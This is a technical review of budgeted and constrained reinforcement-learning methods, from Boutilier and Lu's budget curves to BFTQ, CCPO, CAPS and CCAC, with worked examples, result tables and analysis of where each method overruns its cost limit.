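| Model | Pruning | Segments per state | Time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states | None | 3,066 | 18 min | – |
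| | Mild | 18.3 | 18 s | 4.84 (true value 26.61) |
| | Heavy | 10.4 | 10 s | 4.84 (true value 26.61) |
| | Mild, then none | 480.8 | 29 s | 0.21 (true value 58.77) |
| 1,469 states | Almost none | 251.5 | 5.5 h | – |
| | Mild | 234.2 | 3.0 h | 5.13 (true value 171.6) |
| | Heavy | 25.6 | 24 min | 28.9 (true value 169.3) |
| | Mild, then none | 76.8 | 40 min | 3.9 (true value 167.6) |

The times come from a simple Python prototype on a single 3.5 GHz processor, so the ratios between them are more informative than the times themselves. (In the larger model, the hybrid scheme was faster than mild pruning alone. Its early steps probably used heavier pruning than its label implies.)

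For the 15-state model, an error of 4.84 is 18% of the true value. With mild pruning, the largest relative error was 41%, at a point with a true value of only 4.24. In a safety problem, points with low values may well include the tight budgets that the designer cares about most. The hybrid scheme pruned for 45 steps and then ran the last five exactly, which reduced the largest relative error to 2.3%. It took about half a minute, compared with nearly 18 minutes for the exact solution.

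Boutilier and Lu attribute the hybrid scheme's success to the way errors shrink with each exact step. But discounting at 0.975 guarantees only about a 12% reduction over five steps, and the largest error fell by 96%, so most of the improvement must have come from other features of this model. In the 1,469-state model, the hybrid's largest error was only about a quarter smaller than with mild pruning. A designer should therefore test the scheme on a small version of their problem before relying on it. Boutilier and Lu describe the choice of pruning thresholds as an open question.

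The largest model, with 451,582 states, was solved only with heavy pruning. Each step took 1,168 seconds, so 50 steps would take about 16 hours. The curves averaged fewer than 12 segments per state. The size of the error is unknown because there is no more exact solution for comparison.

### Passing budgets forward

Once the curves are ready, the agent can run the policy, but in each state it reaches it has to use the budget that the plan assigned to that state, rather than subtract what it has spent from its previous budget. In the example, the best plan for an agent that starts with a budget of 1.5 is to follow the main road and then have a budget of 1 at $j$ or 2 at $j'$. The main road uses none of the budget, so subtraction would incorrectly give 1.5 in either state.

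The subtraction rule would lower the agent's reward from 5 to 4.5. With a budget of 1.5 at $j$, the agent could randomise evenly between the levels worth 4 and 5 and earn 4.5. With 1.5 at $j'$, it could spend 2 with probability 3/4 and again earn 4.5. The plan has the same expected cost of 1.5 but earns more because it gives more to $j'$ and less to $j$.

If the agent also had to avoid ever spending more than it had left, it would earn 4 at $j$ and nothing at $j'$, or 2 on average. Under that rule it should have taken the short cut, which earns 4.2. A plan made for an expected budget can thus do badly when the budget is enforced as a strict limit.

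The system therefore has to store an action for every corner of every curve, along with a budget for each possible next state. If the starting budget falls between two corners, the agent makes one extra random draw to choose between them. With a budget of 1.2, for example, it chooses the corner at 1 with probability 0.6 or the corner at 1.5 with probability 0.4, and then follows the plan for that corner.

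*Beyond Hard Constraints* replaces the stored budgets with a formula. If the agent has budget $\beta$ in state $s$, takes action $a$ and reaches state $s'$, its next budget is

$$\beta' = V_c^*(s')+\frac{\beta-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_c^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost achievable from $s'$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable after taking $a$ in $s$. Each next state gets the minimum it needs, and the same amount on top. In the earlier example of a car that closes up behind a lorry, the minimum is 0.4 after a swerve and 0 on a clear road, with nothing to spare. The formula assigns exactly these budgets, as Boutilier and Lu's method would.

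The two methods differ when there is budget to spare. In the example with the main road, both minimums are 0, so the formula gives 1.5 each to $j$ and $j'$, which is less than the 2 needed at $j'$ for the level worth 6. The formula does not depend on reward, so it cannot give more to the state where extra budget would earn more reward.

The loss may be small in practice. *Beyond Hard Constraints* compares the formula with the exact optimum from linear programming in a grid world where moves sometimes go wrong. The formula's policy stayed within the cost limit and earned slightly less reward than the optimum. The gap closed as the moves became more reliable.

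### How much the spending varies

Running the policy correctly controls only the average cost. In the example, an agent with a budget of 1.5 spends either 1 or 2 with equal probability. Boutilier and Lu point out that the dynamic programme can compute the exact variance of spending along with the curves, so a designer can check how much spending varies at each budget before running the policy.

The spread can be large. In the previous section's simulation of 1,000 customers with the 15-state model, the standard deviation was 15.24 per customer, about one and a half times the expected budget of 10.

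The total matters more to the advertiser. If the customers are independent, its standard deviation is $15.24\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 482$, about 5% of the overall budget of 10,000. The simulations are consistent with this. In 30 trials, spending exceeded the overall budget 13 times. Five of those overruns were larger than 3%, and the largest was 11.7%.

This relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of customers. At the same spread per customer, it would be about 48% of the budget for ten customers and 0.15% for a million. The calculation assumes independence, which is plausible for people browsing the web but less so for a fleet of cars. Fog can make every car's trip more dangerous on the same day, and a larger fleet does not average that out.

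A simple precaution is to plan for less than the real limit. If the advertiser planned to spend 9,000 instead of 10,000, spending would have to be about two standard deviations above average to exceed the real limit, assuming the spread stays roughly the same. The full policy earned 15,692 with a total budget of 5,000 and 18,110 with 10,000, a gain of about 0.48 per unit. Because value is concave in the budget, the last 1,000 units can't add more per unit than that average, so giving them up loses at most 484, or less than 3% of the value.

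### Reallocating the budget at every step

Another way to avoid overspending is to reconsider the whole allocation as events unfold. *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998) develops this idea for planning air strikes on many targets with a fixed stock of weapons. The budgets are strict, and for each target a dynamic programme computes the value of having $m$ weapons left at each time, where using $a$ of them leaves exactly $m-a$. During the campaign, the planner divides the remaining weapons among the targets, carries out only the first action for each, observes the results and then repeats the process.

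The loop let Meuleau and colleagues handle hundreds of targets and thousands of weapons, far too many for an exact solution. But they describe it as a heuristic. Each division of the weapons is the best possible under the assumption that weapons stay with the target they are given to. If a target is destroyed early, its unused weapons can go to another, and the optimal policy would account for this from the start.

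Boutilier and Lu use the same loop with their budget curves. After each step, a greedy algorithm divides the remaining money among the customers according to their current states. They compared this with the full BMDP policy, which fixes each customer's expected budget at the start and passes budgets forward as planned, and with the strict per-customer rule from the previous section. The table shows the total value for 1,000 customers.

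| Model and total budget | Full policy | Strict per customer | Repeated reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states, 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 15 states, 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 15 states, 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 15 states, 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |
| 451,582 states, 15 | 113,358 | 112,879 | 99,236 |
| 451,582 states, 25 | 157,228 | 157,442 | 142,047 |

In the small model, reallocation stayed within the total budget in all 100 trials and lost almost no value. With the tightest budget, it earned 4.5% more than the full policy, probably because it moved money from customers who had lost interest to more promising ones. This gain is too large to be noise. The results varied by about 830 between trials, so an average over 100 trials is accurate to about 83. The differences at 2,000 and 5,000 could be due to chance.

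In the largest model, reallocation again prevented overspending but reduced the value by 12% at the tighter budget and 10% at the looser one. Boutilier and Lu report this loss without explaining it.

The advertiser has little influence in this model. In his slides on this work, *Budget Allocation for Sequential Customer Engagement*, Boutilier calls the models built from the advertiser's data unsatisfying because the best policies mostly do nothing. He and Lu had to invent the costs and guess at the effects of the actions. If advertisements hardly change what customers do, moving money between customers can't gain much. That explains why reallocation did not help, but not why it did harm.

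The repeated reallocation itself seems to cause the loss. Staying within the budget does not explain it, because the strict rule per customer also hardly ever overspent, by 0.16% at most with a budget of 25, and still earned about as much as the full policy.

The heavy pruning in this model may be the cause. It merged segments whose slopes differed by as much as 2. Reallocation ranks the customers by the slopes of their curves at every step, while the full policy does so only at the start. Repeating the comparison on the 1,469-state model, with and without heavy pruning, would test this explanation.

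Later theory suggests that reallocation is sound in principle. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2022), in *Reoptimization Nearly Solves Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a policy that periodically re-solves a relaxed version of the whole problem as a linear program. For $N$ identical processes, the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling $N$ halves the bound on the loss. Their result assumes that the planner solves the relaxed problem properly each time, and a planner using a heavily pruned set of curves may not.

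Reallocation also needs a central planner that knows the state of every process. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) criticises Boutilier and Lu's approach for this, saying that it scales poorly and requires heavy communication. The paper adds that the value functions require a lot of computation when there are many budget levels.

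The greedy algorithm divided a budget among 1,000 customers in about 1.5 milliseconds, so computing the allocation is fast enough at the scale of these experiments. Communication is a more serious problem for vehicles or robots, because a car that loses contact with the planner can't receive a new budget and has to continue with its last one.

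## Learning a budgeted policy from data

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm requires the probability of every next state, and it sorts those states by how much value a unit of budget adds in each. A self-driving car can't meet either requirement, because the positions and speeds of other vehicles vary continuously, which makes the next states infinite in number, and nobody knows the probability that the lorry ahead will brake. Carrara and colleagues therefore learn the policy from recorded experience with an algorithm called Budgeted Fitted-Q (BFTQ). It is named after Fitted-Q, an older method that estimates the value of actions by repeatedly fitting a function to recorded steps.

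### How the algorithm works

Each record contains the state, the action, the budget for the next step, the reward, the cost and the state that followed. BFTQ uses these records to estimate two functions. $Q_r(s,a,\beta_a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy with a budget of $\beta_a$. $Q_c(s,a,\beta_a)$ is the expected discounted cost of doing the same. Neither function takes the current budget $\beta$ as an input, because $\beta$ limits which actions the policy may choose but does not affect what happens after them.

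Both estimates start at zero. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. For the next state $s'$ in each record, it evaluates $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ for every action and every budget on a grid.
2. It treats each result as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical, and finds the upper edge of the points' convex hull.
3. It finds the two neighbouring corners whose costs lie on either side of the recorded budget $\beta_a$, and mixes them so that the expected cost equals $\beta_a$.
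4. It multiplies the reward and cost of this mixture by $\gamma$ and adds the reward and cost in the record. The two sums are the new targets for that record.
5. It fits $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ to the targets by regression.

If the corners have costs $q_c^1\le\beta<q_c^2$, the policy picks the costlier one with probability

$$p=\frac{\beta-q_c^1}{q_c^2-q_c^1}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a car is behind a lorry with a budget of 0.1, and that these are its options:

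| Action | Next budget | $Q_c$ | $Q_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in lane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Overtake | 0.1 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Overtake | 0.25 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| Speed up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14 |

The last option drops out because it has a higher expected cost and a lower expected reward than overtaking with a next budget of 0.25. Staying in lane with a next budget of 0.1 also drops out because it lies below the line from (0, 10) to (0.15, 13). The budget of 0.1 lies between the costs at the two ends of that line, so $p=0.1/0.15=2/3$. The car overtakes with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays in lane with a next budget of 0, for an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 12. If a recorded step with a reward of 0.8 and no cost led to this situation, its new targets would be 12.8 for reward and 0.1 for cost.

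A reviewer of the paper by Carrara and colleagues asked how the budget could lie between the costs of two options when every option ought to respect it. Only the average cost has to stay within the budget, so the mixture may include overtaking at a cost of 0.15.

The same calculation in exact form is the budgeted Bellman optimality equation. With $Q=(Q_r,Q_c)$ and $R=(r,c)$,

$$Q^*(s,a,\beta_a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a',\beta'}\pi(a',\beta'\mid s',\beta_a)\,Q^*(s',a',\beta').$$

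Here $\pi$ is the greedy policy, which chooses among the options using the same three conditions that define an optimal policy. In an ordinary MDP, the inner sum reduces to the value of the best action. In a budgeted MDP, computing it requires solving a small constrained problem for every state and budget. Carrara and colleagues prove that mixing two corners of the hull solves this problem, as in exact planning. Since BFTQ has no access to $P$, it uses the one next state in each record, and the regression averages over similar records.

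In their implementation, a single neural network estimates both functions. It takes the state and the next budget as inputs and outputs a reward value and a cost value for every action. The state may contain dozens of numbers and the budget is only one, so the budget first passes through a small layer of its own to keep the state from outweighing it.

Computing the hulls is the slowest step. With five driving actions and 101 budgets from 0 to 1, each next state has 505 points. The driving test required 150,000 hulls, one for each of 10,000 records in each of 15 rounds. Hulls in the same round don't depend on each other, so the work is easy to divide among processors.

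The operator sets the budget for the first step only, and the policy picks a new one at each later step. The budget can rise or fall during a run, but the expected total cost stays within the original budget, provided the estimates of $Q_c$ are right.

That reviewer also questioned a comment in the pseudocode that the budget is "always respected", and the doubt was justified. When no two corners surround the budget, the pseudocode selects the action with the highest reward. This is correct if the budget is larger than every cost on the hull. If it is smaller than all of them, the rule picks the most rewarding action just when the budget is tightest. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the budget is feasible, but a small error in a learned $Q_c$ is enough to produce it at a budget of 0. Anyone implementing BFTQ should choose the action with the lowest cost there. (In the detailed version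 of the algorithm, Carrara and colleagues also print one comparison the wrong way round. The search should stop at the first corner whose cost exceeds the budget.)

### Why the loop may not converge

Ordinary value iteration repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which turns one set of value estimates into the next. This operator is a contraction, so if two sets of estimates differ by at most 1, they differ by at most $\gamma$ after one round and $\gamma^2$ after two. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this property ensures that the operator has only one fixed point, a set of estimates it leaves unchanged, and that repeated rounds approach it quickly.

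According to Theorem 2 of Carrara and colleagues, the budgeted operator is not a contraction in any BMDP with at least two actions, and a single round can magnify a difference by any factor.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 0.001, their counterexample compares two sets of estimates. In the first, a safe action has no cost and no reward, while a risky one has a cost of 0.001 and a reward of $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. The second set is identical except that every cost is 0.001 higher, so the budget allows only the safe action. One step earlier, after discounting, the two estimates of reward differ by 1, which is a thousand times the original difference in cost.

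The theorem means the loop is not guaranteed to converge. The optimal values are a fixed point, but there may be others, so even if the loop converges, it may reach the wrong values. BFTQ may still work on a given problem, and Carrara and colleagues saw it converge in their tests. Evaluating a fixed budgeted policy is still a contraction, so the difficulty comes from the policy improvement step.

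In an early version of the paper, Carrara and colleagues conjectured that the operator is a contraction for smooth value functions. "Smooth" here means that for any two options in the same state,

$$|Q_r^1-Q_r^2|\le L\,|Q_c^1-Q_c^2|\quad\text{with}\quad L<\frac1\gamma-1 .$$

In other words, a small difference in cost cannot come with a large difference in reward. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $R$, their hulls are also within $R$of each other. If the hulls have slope at most $L$, the rewards at a given budget then differ by at most $(L+1)R$. Discounting multiplies this bound by $\gamma$, and $\gamma(L+1)$ is below 1 exactly when $L$ meets the condition. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=0.05$, differences shrink by at least 5.5% per round.

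One reviewer questioned why the authors called this a conjecture when they had argued for it in the appendix, and raised the paper's score after they turned it into a theorem. Both lead authors restate the theorem in their doctoral theses, Carrara's *Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems optimization with user adaptation* (2019) and Leurent's *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020). Neither thesis extends it to non-smooth value functions. Leurent warns that the loop could diverge if the slope is too steep, and suggests L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, to encourage smoothness.

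In their slides, Carrara and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions strong, and none of their three experiments meets them. Two of the experiments use $\gamma=1$, for which $L$ would have to be negative. The driving test uses $\gamma=0.9$, which allows a slope of up to 0.11. Measuring reward in larger units can reduce a finite slope. On an empty road, however, the slope between speeding up and slowing down is infinite in any units, because both actions have zero cost but earn different rewards.

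Even where the condition holds at the start, every function the loop produces must be smooth, and so must the limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example of a limit that falls outside the required set. Halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but repeated halving approaches 0, which is outside that set, so halving has no fixed point there.

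A more plausible reason the experiments converged is that the episodes were short. When a task lasts at most $H$ steps, working backwards from the end gives the exact answer after $H$ rounds, even without a contraction. This argument applies directly to the dialogue test, which had at most 10 turns and 11 rounds and included the turn number in its state. It applies less well to the other two tests because their states did not include the time step.

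Even with short episodes, learning is still sensitive to small errors. A learned $Q_c$ always contains some error, and near a steep part of the hull, a small error in the estimated cost can change the chosen action and therefore the targets for every earlier step. This may be why Carrara and colleagues called the amount of regularisation "decisive" in the dialogue test.

### Collecting data at every level of risk

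BFTQ can only learn about situations that appear in its records. Reinforcement-learning programs usually collect data with an $\epsilon$-greedy strategy, which takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action that currently looks best. If the program judges actions only by reward, it soon spends most of its time on risky behaviour and records little about the cautious alternatives. BFTQ then has little data from which to learn how to act on a small budget.

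Carrara and colleagues instead draw each episode's starting budget at random from the whole range. At each step, the program either follows its current budgeted policy or picks a random action and next budget, where the next budget can't exceed the current one on average. It retrains the policy after each group of episodes and uses the new policy to collect the next group.

The method was tested in a small maze with two corridors. One has high rewards and high costs, and the other has low rewards and no costs. The largest reward in each is at the far end, so the program has to explore deeply to find it. Episodes last nine steps, and random noise disturbs every move. With the ordinary strategy, the program concentrated on the risky corridor and ignored the safe one, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. With random starting budgets, it explored both corridors, and the policy did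 well across the range. As the budget grew, the trained policy gradually shifted from the safe corridor to the risky one, which it could only do by randomising between them.

The program can't skip this by relabeling its data, because relabeling adds the missing budgets but not the missing places. *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2018), which introduced BFTQ, suggests copying each record once for every budget from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The maze doesn't respond to the budget, so a step recorded with a budget of 0.1 is equally good evidence about what would have happened with 0.7. But according to the settings on the project page, the corridor test copied records this way for both strategies, and the ordinary strategy still failed.

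The maze was designed to expose this weakness, and the training was repeated with only four random seeds. The settings also list 5,000 training passes for the ordinary strategy and 1,000 for the other, so exploration may not have been the only difference. Still, however long a network trains, it can't learn a corridor's rewards from records that hardly include the corridor.

BFTQ's data collection does little to limit harm during training, even though it varies the budget. Half of all episodes start with a budget above 0.5. Even at a budget of 0, the random steps restrict only the next budget, not the action, so an exploring car may still turn into the oncoming lane. BFTQ therefore needs to be trained in a simulator or on existing records. Records of ordinary driving may contain too few risky manoeuvres to learn a policy for large budgets, the reverse of the corridor problem.

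### Comparison with ten separate policies

The simplest way to get a range of trade-offs is to train several ordinary policies, each with a different penalty weight $\lambda$ on cost. Carrara and colleagues called this baseline FTQ($\lambda$) and compared ten such policies with one BFTQ model on two simulated tasks.

The dialogue task uses the form-filling system with three items to complete. The speech recogniser gets 60% of spoken answers wrong, and each request to use the keypad makes the user hang up with probability 0.25. There is no discounting, so the expected cost equals the share of conversations that end in a hang-up. If the system asks for the keypad at most once per conversation, a budget of 0.1 lets it ask in up to 40% of conversations.

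Two sample conversations show the range of behaviour. With a budget of 0, the system never asked for keypad answers. It kept asking the user to repeat spoken answers until it reached the turn limit, and the task failed. With a budget of 0.5, it asked first for spoken answers and then three times for keypad answers, and the user hung up at the third keypad request. Carrara wanted such a policy for the first conversations with new users, whom a company can easily lose.

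The driving task was the two-lane road, with two to six other vehicles whose behaviour varied at random. The table gives the main settings for both tasks.

| | Dialogue | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.9 |
| Random seeds | 6 | 10 |
| Test runs per trained model | 1,000 | 150 |
| Rounds of fitting | 11 | 15 |
| Training passes per round, BFTQ | 5,000 | 5,000 |
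| Training passes per round, each baseline policy | 5,000 | 400 |

On both tasks, BFTQ's reward–cost curve was almost as good as that of the ten policies, though the authors give no figure for the gap. BFTQ's results varied less between seeds, and the authors judged that it gave better control over expected cost. On the dialogue task, it stayed within every budget.

A single model is easier to store and adjust than ten, but training it doesn't necessarily take less computation. On the dialogue task, BFTQ needed a tenth as many training passes as the ten baseline policies together. On the driving task, it needed 75,000 passes against the baseline's 60,000, used a larger network, and also had to compute the hulls. The baseline also used a learning rate ten times higher for driving, and no regularisation, which may explain some of its extra variation between seeds.

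The stronger argument for BFTQ is that the operator can enter the acceptable hang-up rate directly. With a penalty weight, someone has to run the trained policy to find out what rate it gives, and Leurent notes that the results are noisy enough to require a lot of simulation.

The 2018 paper illustrates the difference in 30 random worlds, where the program must cross a field of holes to reach a goal. The budget limits the probability of falling in. Carrara and colleagues found that penalty weights of 10 or less produced reckless policies and weights of 100 or more produced very cautious ones. No weight they tried gave a failure rate near 0.3. BFTQ could aim for any rate. It used almost the whole budget when the budget was 0.67 or less, and above that level extra risk brought no further reward.

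This comparison is a little unfair to the baseline. The weights were a factor of ten apart, and choosing at random between the reckless and the cautious policy at the start of each run would also have given a failure rate of 0.3. One reviewer of the 2019 paper made a related complaint, that its introduction did not mention that a set of ordinary policies could already provide a range of behaviours. The reviewer wanted the paper to present BFTQ as a better way to get that range, and the results support this more modest claim for the dialogue task.

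### The failure at a budget of 0

On the driving task, BFTQ exceeded its budget. With a budget of 0, the car should never have entered the oncoming lane, but its average cost was about 0.1. Each step in that lane costs $1/H$, and discounting can only reduce the total, so the car spent at least a tenth of its time there on average.

Chance can't explain this result. If the total cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.1, the standard error over 150 runs is at most 0.025, and the result combines ten trained models.

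Carrara and colleagues published video clips of the car driving slowly and cautiously at a budget of 0. These clips would not have revealed the problem, because the car may well drive like that on most trips and still have an average cost of 0.1.

Carrara and colleagues conclude that the network underestimated $Q_c$. They suggest two possible causes: BFTQ uses sampled next states instead of true probabilities, and the network only approximates the value functions. Both would produce errors, but neither explains why the network underestimated costs instead of overestimating them.

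The way the policy selects actions probably favours the options whose cost the network has underestimated most. At each step, the policy searches 505 combinations of action and budget for high estimated reward at low estimated cost. If many of them have a true cost of 0.05 and the network's errors are about that large, some of the estimates will be 0 or less, and a policy with a budget of 0 will treat those options as having no cost.

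The mistake then spreads to earlier time steps, because the mixture in step 3 is constructed so that its estimated cost equals the budget, and the earlier targets are calculated as if the policy will stay within it. Only data on the actual costs of those particular actions can correct the estimate. Cost was easier to estimate in the dialogue task, because all of it came from one action with a constant chance of a hang-up. In driving, estimating the cost requires predicting how long the car will remain in the oncoming lane and whether traffic will let it return.

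A designer can detect this kind of failure with a few tests:

- Run the trained policy many times at each of several budgets, including 0, and plot the average cost against the budget. Any point clearly above the diagonal is a violation.
- Compare the cost that the network predicts at the start of each run with the average cost that follows. If it predicts 0 and the average is 0.1, the cost estimate is wrong.
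- Run a simple policy that never leaves its lane. If it has a cost of 0, a budget of 0 was feasible and the learning is at fault.

The designer has to test the trained model that will be deployed. Carrara and colleagues plot averages over seeds with 95% confidence intervals, which describe how the training procedure performs, but a single model's costs may be higher than the average. The test also needs enough conversations, because a short one can easily miss a small overrun. At a true hang-up rate of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.01 with 1,000 conversations and 0.025 with 150.

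The need for these tests reduces BFTQ's advantage. Carrara and colleagues present BFTQ as needing no extra runs to find the cost of each setting, whereas the baseline needs many. But if the realised cost can differ from the budget by 0.1, someone has to measure it for BFTQ too. They can then correct an overrun at a moderate budget by entering a lower one. A budget of 0 cannot be lowered, so a car that must never use the oncoming lane needs a separate rule that blocks the manoeuvre.

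## Training one neural policy for many budgets

BFTQ compares every action at every budget on a grid, which is feasible for a car with five actions but not for a robot whose motors accept any value in a range. Later methods train a neural network that takes the state and the budget as inputs and outputs an action directly. The budget stays the same throughout the run or changes by a fixed formula, whereas in BFTQ the policy chooses the budget for its next step. Which method to use depends mainly on whether the designer has a simulator or only recorded data.

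### Learning from three limits in a simulator

A designer with a simulator could add the budget to the state and run the Lagrangian method at a few different budgets. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this on simulated robots. The robots earn rewards for running fast or moving in a circle. They incur costs for leaving a permitted area and, in the running tasks, for going too fast. Training used limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests used 13 limits from 10 to 70. At the ten limits not used in training, one version of this approach exceeded the limit by 6 to 15 on average, depending on the task.

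Their own method, CCPO, has two parts. The first estimates how good each action is at limits for which there are no data. It assumes that the value splits into two factors:

$$Q(s,a\mid\beta)=\psi(s,a)^\top z(\beta).$$

Here $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and $z(\beta)$ is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. Reward and cost each have their own function of this form. Every recorded step helps to fit $\psi$, whatever the limit was. Only $z$ has to extend to new limits, which is easier because its input is a single number. If the weights change smoothly with the limit, data from three limits may be enough to estimate the weights for the others.

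The second part trains the policy $\pi$. For each limit, including those without data, it calculates improved action probabilities:

$$q(a\mid s,\beta)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s,\beta)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid\beta)-\lambda_\beta\,Q_c(s,a\mid\beta)}{\eta_\beta}\Big).$$

Actions with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost become more likely. The multiplier $\lambda_\beta$ sets how heavily cost is penalised at limit $\beta$, and $\eta_\beta$ controls how far the probabilities move from the current policy. Solving a convex optimisation problem gives both values. The network then learns to reproduce the improved probabilities for all limits at once.

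The ordinary Lagrangian method adjusts its Lagrange multiplier after measuring the cost of actual runs. CCPO calculates the multiplier from estimated values, so it needs no runs at the new limit.

The table shows how far each method exceeded the ten new limits on average. The last two columns are for a baseline that trains a separate policy for each limit and, at every step, combines the two whose limits are closest to the new one.

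| Task | CCPO | Budget added to state (SAC) | Combined policies (PPO) | Combined policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

(SAC, PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, here with a Lagrange multiplier added.)

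CCPO had the lowest excess on three of the five tasks. On Drone-Circle, the PPO combination was slightly safer but earned a reward of only 343, compared with 626 for CCPO. On Ant-Run, the TRPO combination almost never exceeded the limit and earned only 8% less than CCPO, so a designer who puts safety first would choose it.

The averages also don't show how large an overrun is relative to each limit. An excess of 1.49 is about 2% of a limit of 70 but 15% of a limit of 10.

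Yao and colleagues removed each part of CCPO in turn to measure its contribution. Without the shared value estimates, the average excess at new limits rose from 0.47 to 7.74 on Drone-Circle and from 3.25 to 12.01 on Ant-Run. Removing the other part raised it only to 2.73 and 3.96. Most of the safety on these harder tasks therefore came from estimating values well at limits without data.

The main comparison does not include choosing at random between two trained policies before each run, an option raised earlier for BFTQ's baseline. If the policies for limits of 20 and 40 each meet their own limit, using each with equal probability would meet a limit of 30 on average. But mixing these two policies can't produce a policy for a limit of 10.

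### Imitating recorded runs

A robot in a simulator can break a safety limit without hurting anyone. Where there is no good simulator, the policy has to learn from recordings of past runs, which is called offline learning. The network then has to estimate the results of actions that aren't in the recordings, with no trial runs to correct its mistakes.

One way around this is to imitate recorded runs. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with CDT, a transformer, which is the type of network behind language models. CDT learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it and from the total reward and cost over the rest of the run. At run time, the operator enters a target reward and a target cost, and the network produces actions typical of a run with those totals. In the paper's tests, the actual cost closely followed the target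 but levelled off when the target was higher than any cost in the data.

The operator has to choose a reward target and a cost limit that are compatible, which is difficult. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that performance can suffer if no recorded run combines a reward that high with a cost that low. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that CDT often broke its limits, especially small ones.

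TREBI, another method from 2023, plans with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise. It keeps its plans close to the recorded behaviour, which is a disadvantage when that behaviour was unsafe. Guo and colleagues tested CDT and TREBI on nine robot tasks. In eight of them, fewer than 10% of the recorded runs had stayed within the budget. CDT's average cost was 1.84 times the budget, and TREBI's was 3.42 times.

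*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a sequence model like CDT with an added cost penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods.

### Checking each action against the cost still to come

Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) does not imitate whole runs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train at least two policies, one that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. They also learn an estimate of future reward, $Q_r$, and an estimate of the lowest achievable future cost, $Q_c$. At each step, CAPS does the following:

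1. It asks every policy for an action.
2. It keeps the actions for which the cost so far plus $Q_c$ is within the budget.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest $Q_r$, or the one with the lowest $Q_c$ if none remain.

For example, if a run has a budget of 20 and has already used 12, an action passes only if the lowest further cost it can lead to is 8 or less. The operator can change the budget at any time because only this check uses it. Two policies were nearly as good as four, and eight did little better.

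CAPS subtracts past costs from the budget, which can fail when outcomes are random. Chemingui and colleagues prove that even then, if the budget can be met, the expected cost exceeds it by at most $T\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in minimum future cost between two states that could follow the same action.

In the earlier example of a car that closes up behind a lorry, the minimum future cost is 0.4 if the car has to swerve and 0 if it doesn't, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.4. Over 15 steps the bound allows an excess of 6, but the total cost in the driving problem can't be more than 1. The bound is therefore informative only when outcomes are close to certain.

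Another weakness of CAPS is that it selects actions using estimates based on two different future policies. $Q_r$ estimates the reward if the car pursues reward without restraint after this step, while $Q_c$ estimates the cost if the car always avoids cost after this step. No single policy does both, so CAPS may move the car towards a large reward that the check then stops it from collecting.

### Building in caution about cost

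All such checks depend on the cost estimate, which a network can set too low, as BFTQ's did in its driving test. Guo and colleagues designed their method, CCAC, to err toward overestimating cost.

One method treats the total cost of each recorded run as its starting budget and subtracts each cost as it occurs. A network learns to generate new state-action pairs for a given budget, and a classifier selects those likely to exceed it. Training then forces the average estimated cost of the selected pairs above a threshold. The policy learns to avoid these pairs because it has to keep its own estimated cost within the budget.

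On all nine of Guo and colleagues' tasks, CCAC stayed within the budget, with an average cost of 0.39 times the budget. They also deleted all runs below a certain cost from the data, retrained CCAC, and set a budget of half that cost. Its average cost was then 0.25 times the budget, so it could meet budgets that no run in its data had met. They suggest that CCAC can pick out safe stretches in unsafe runs.

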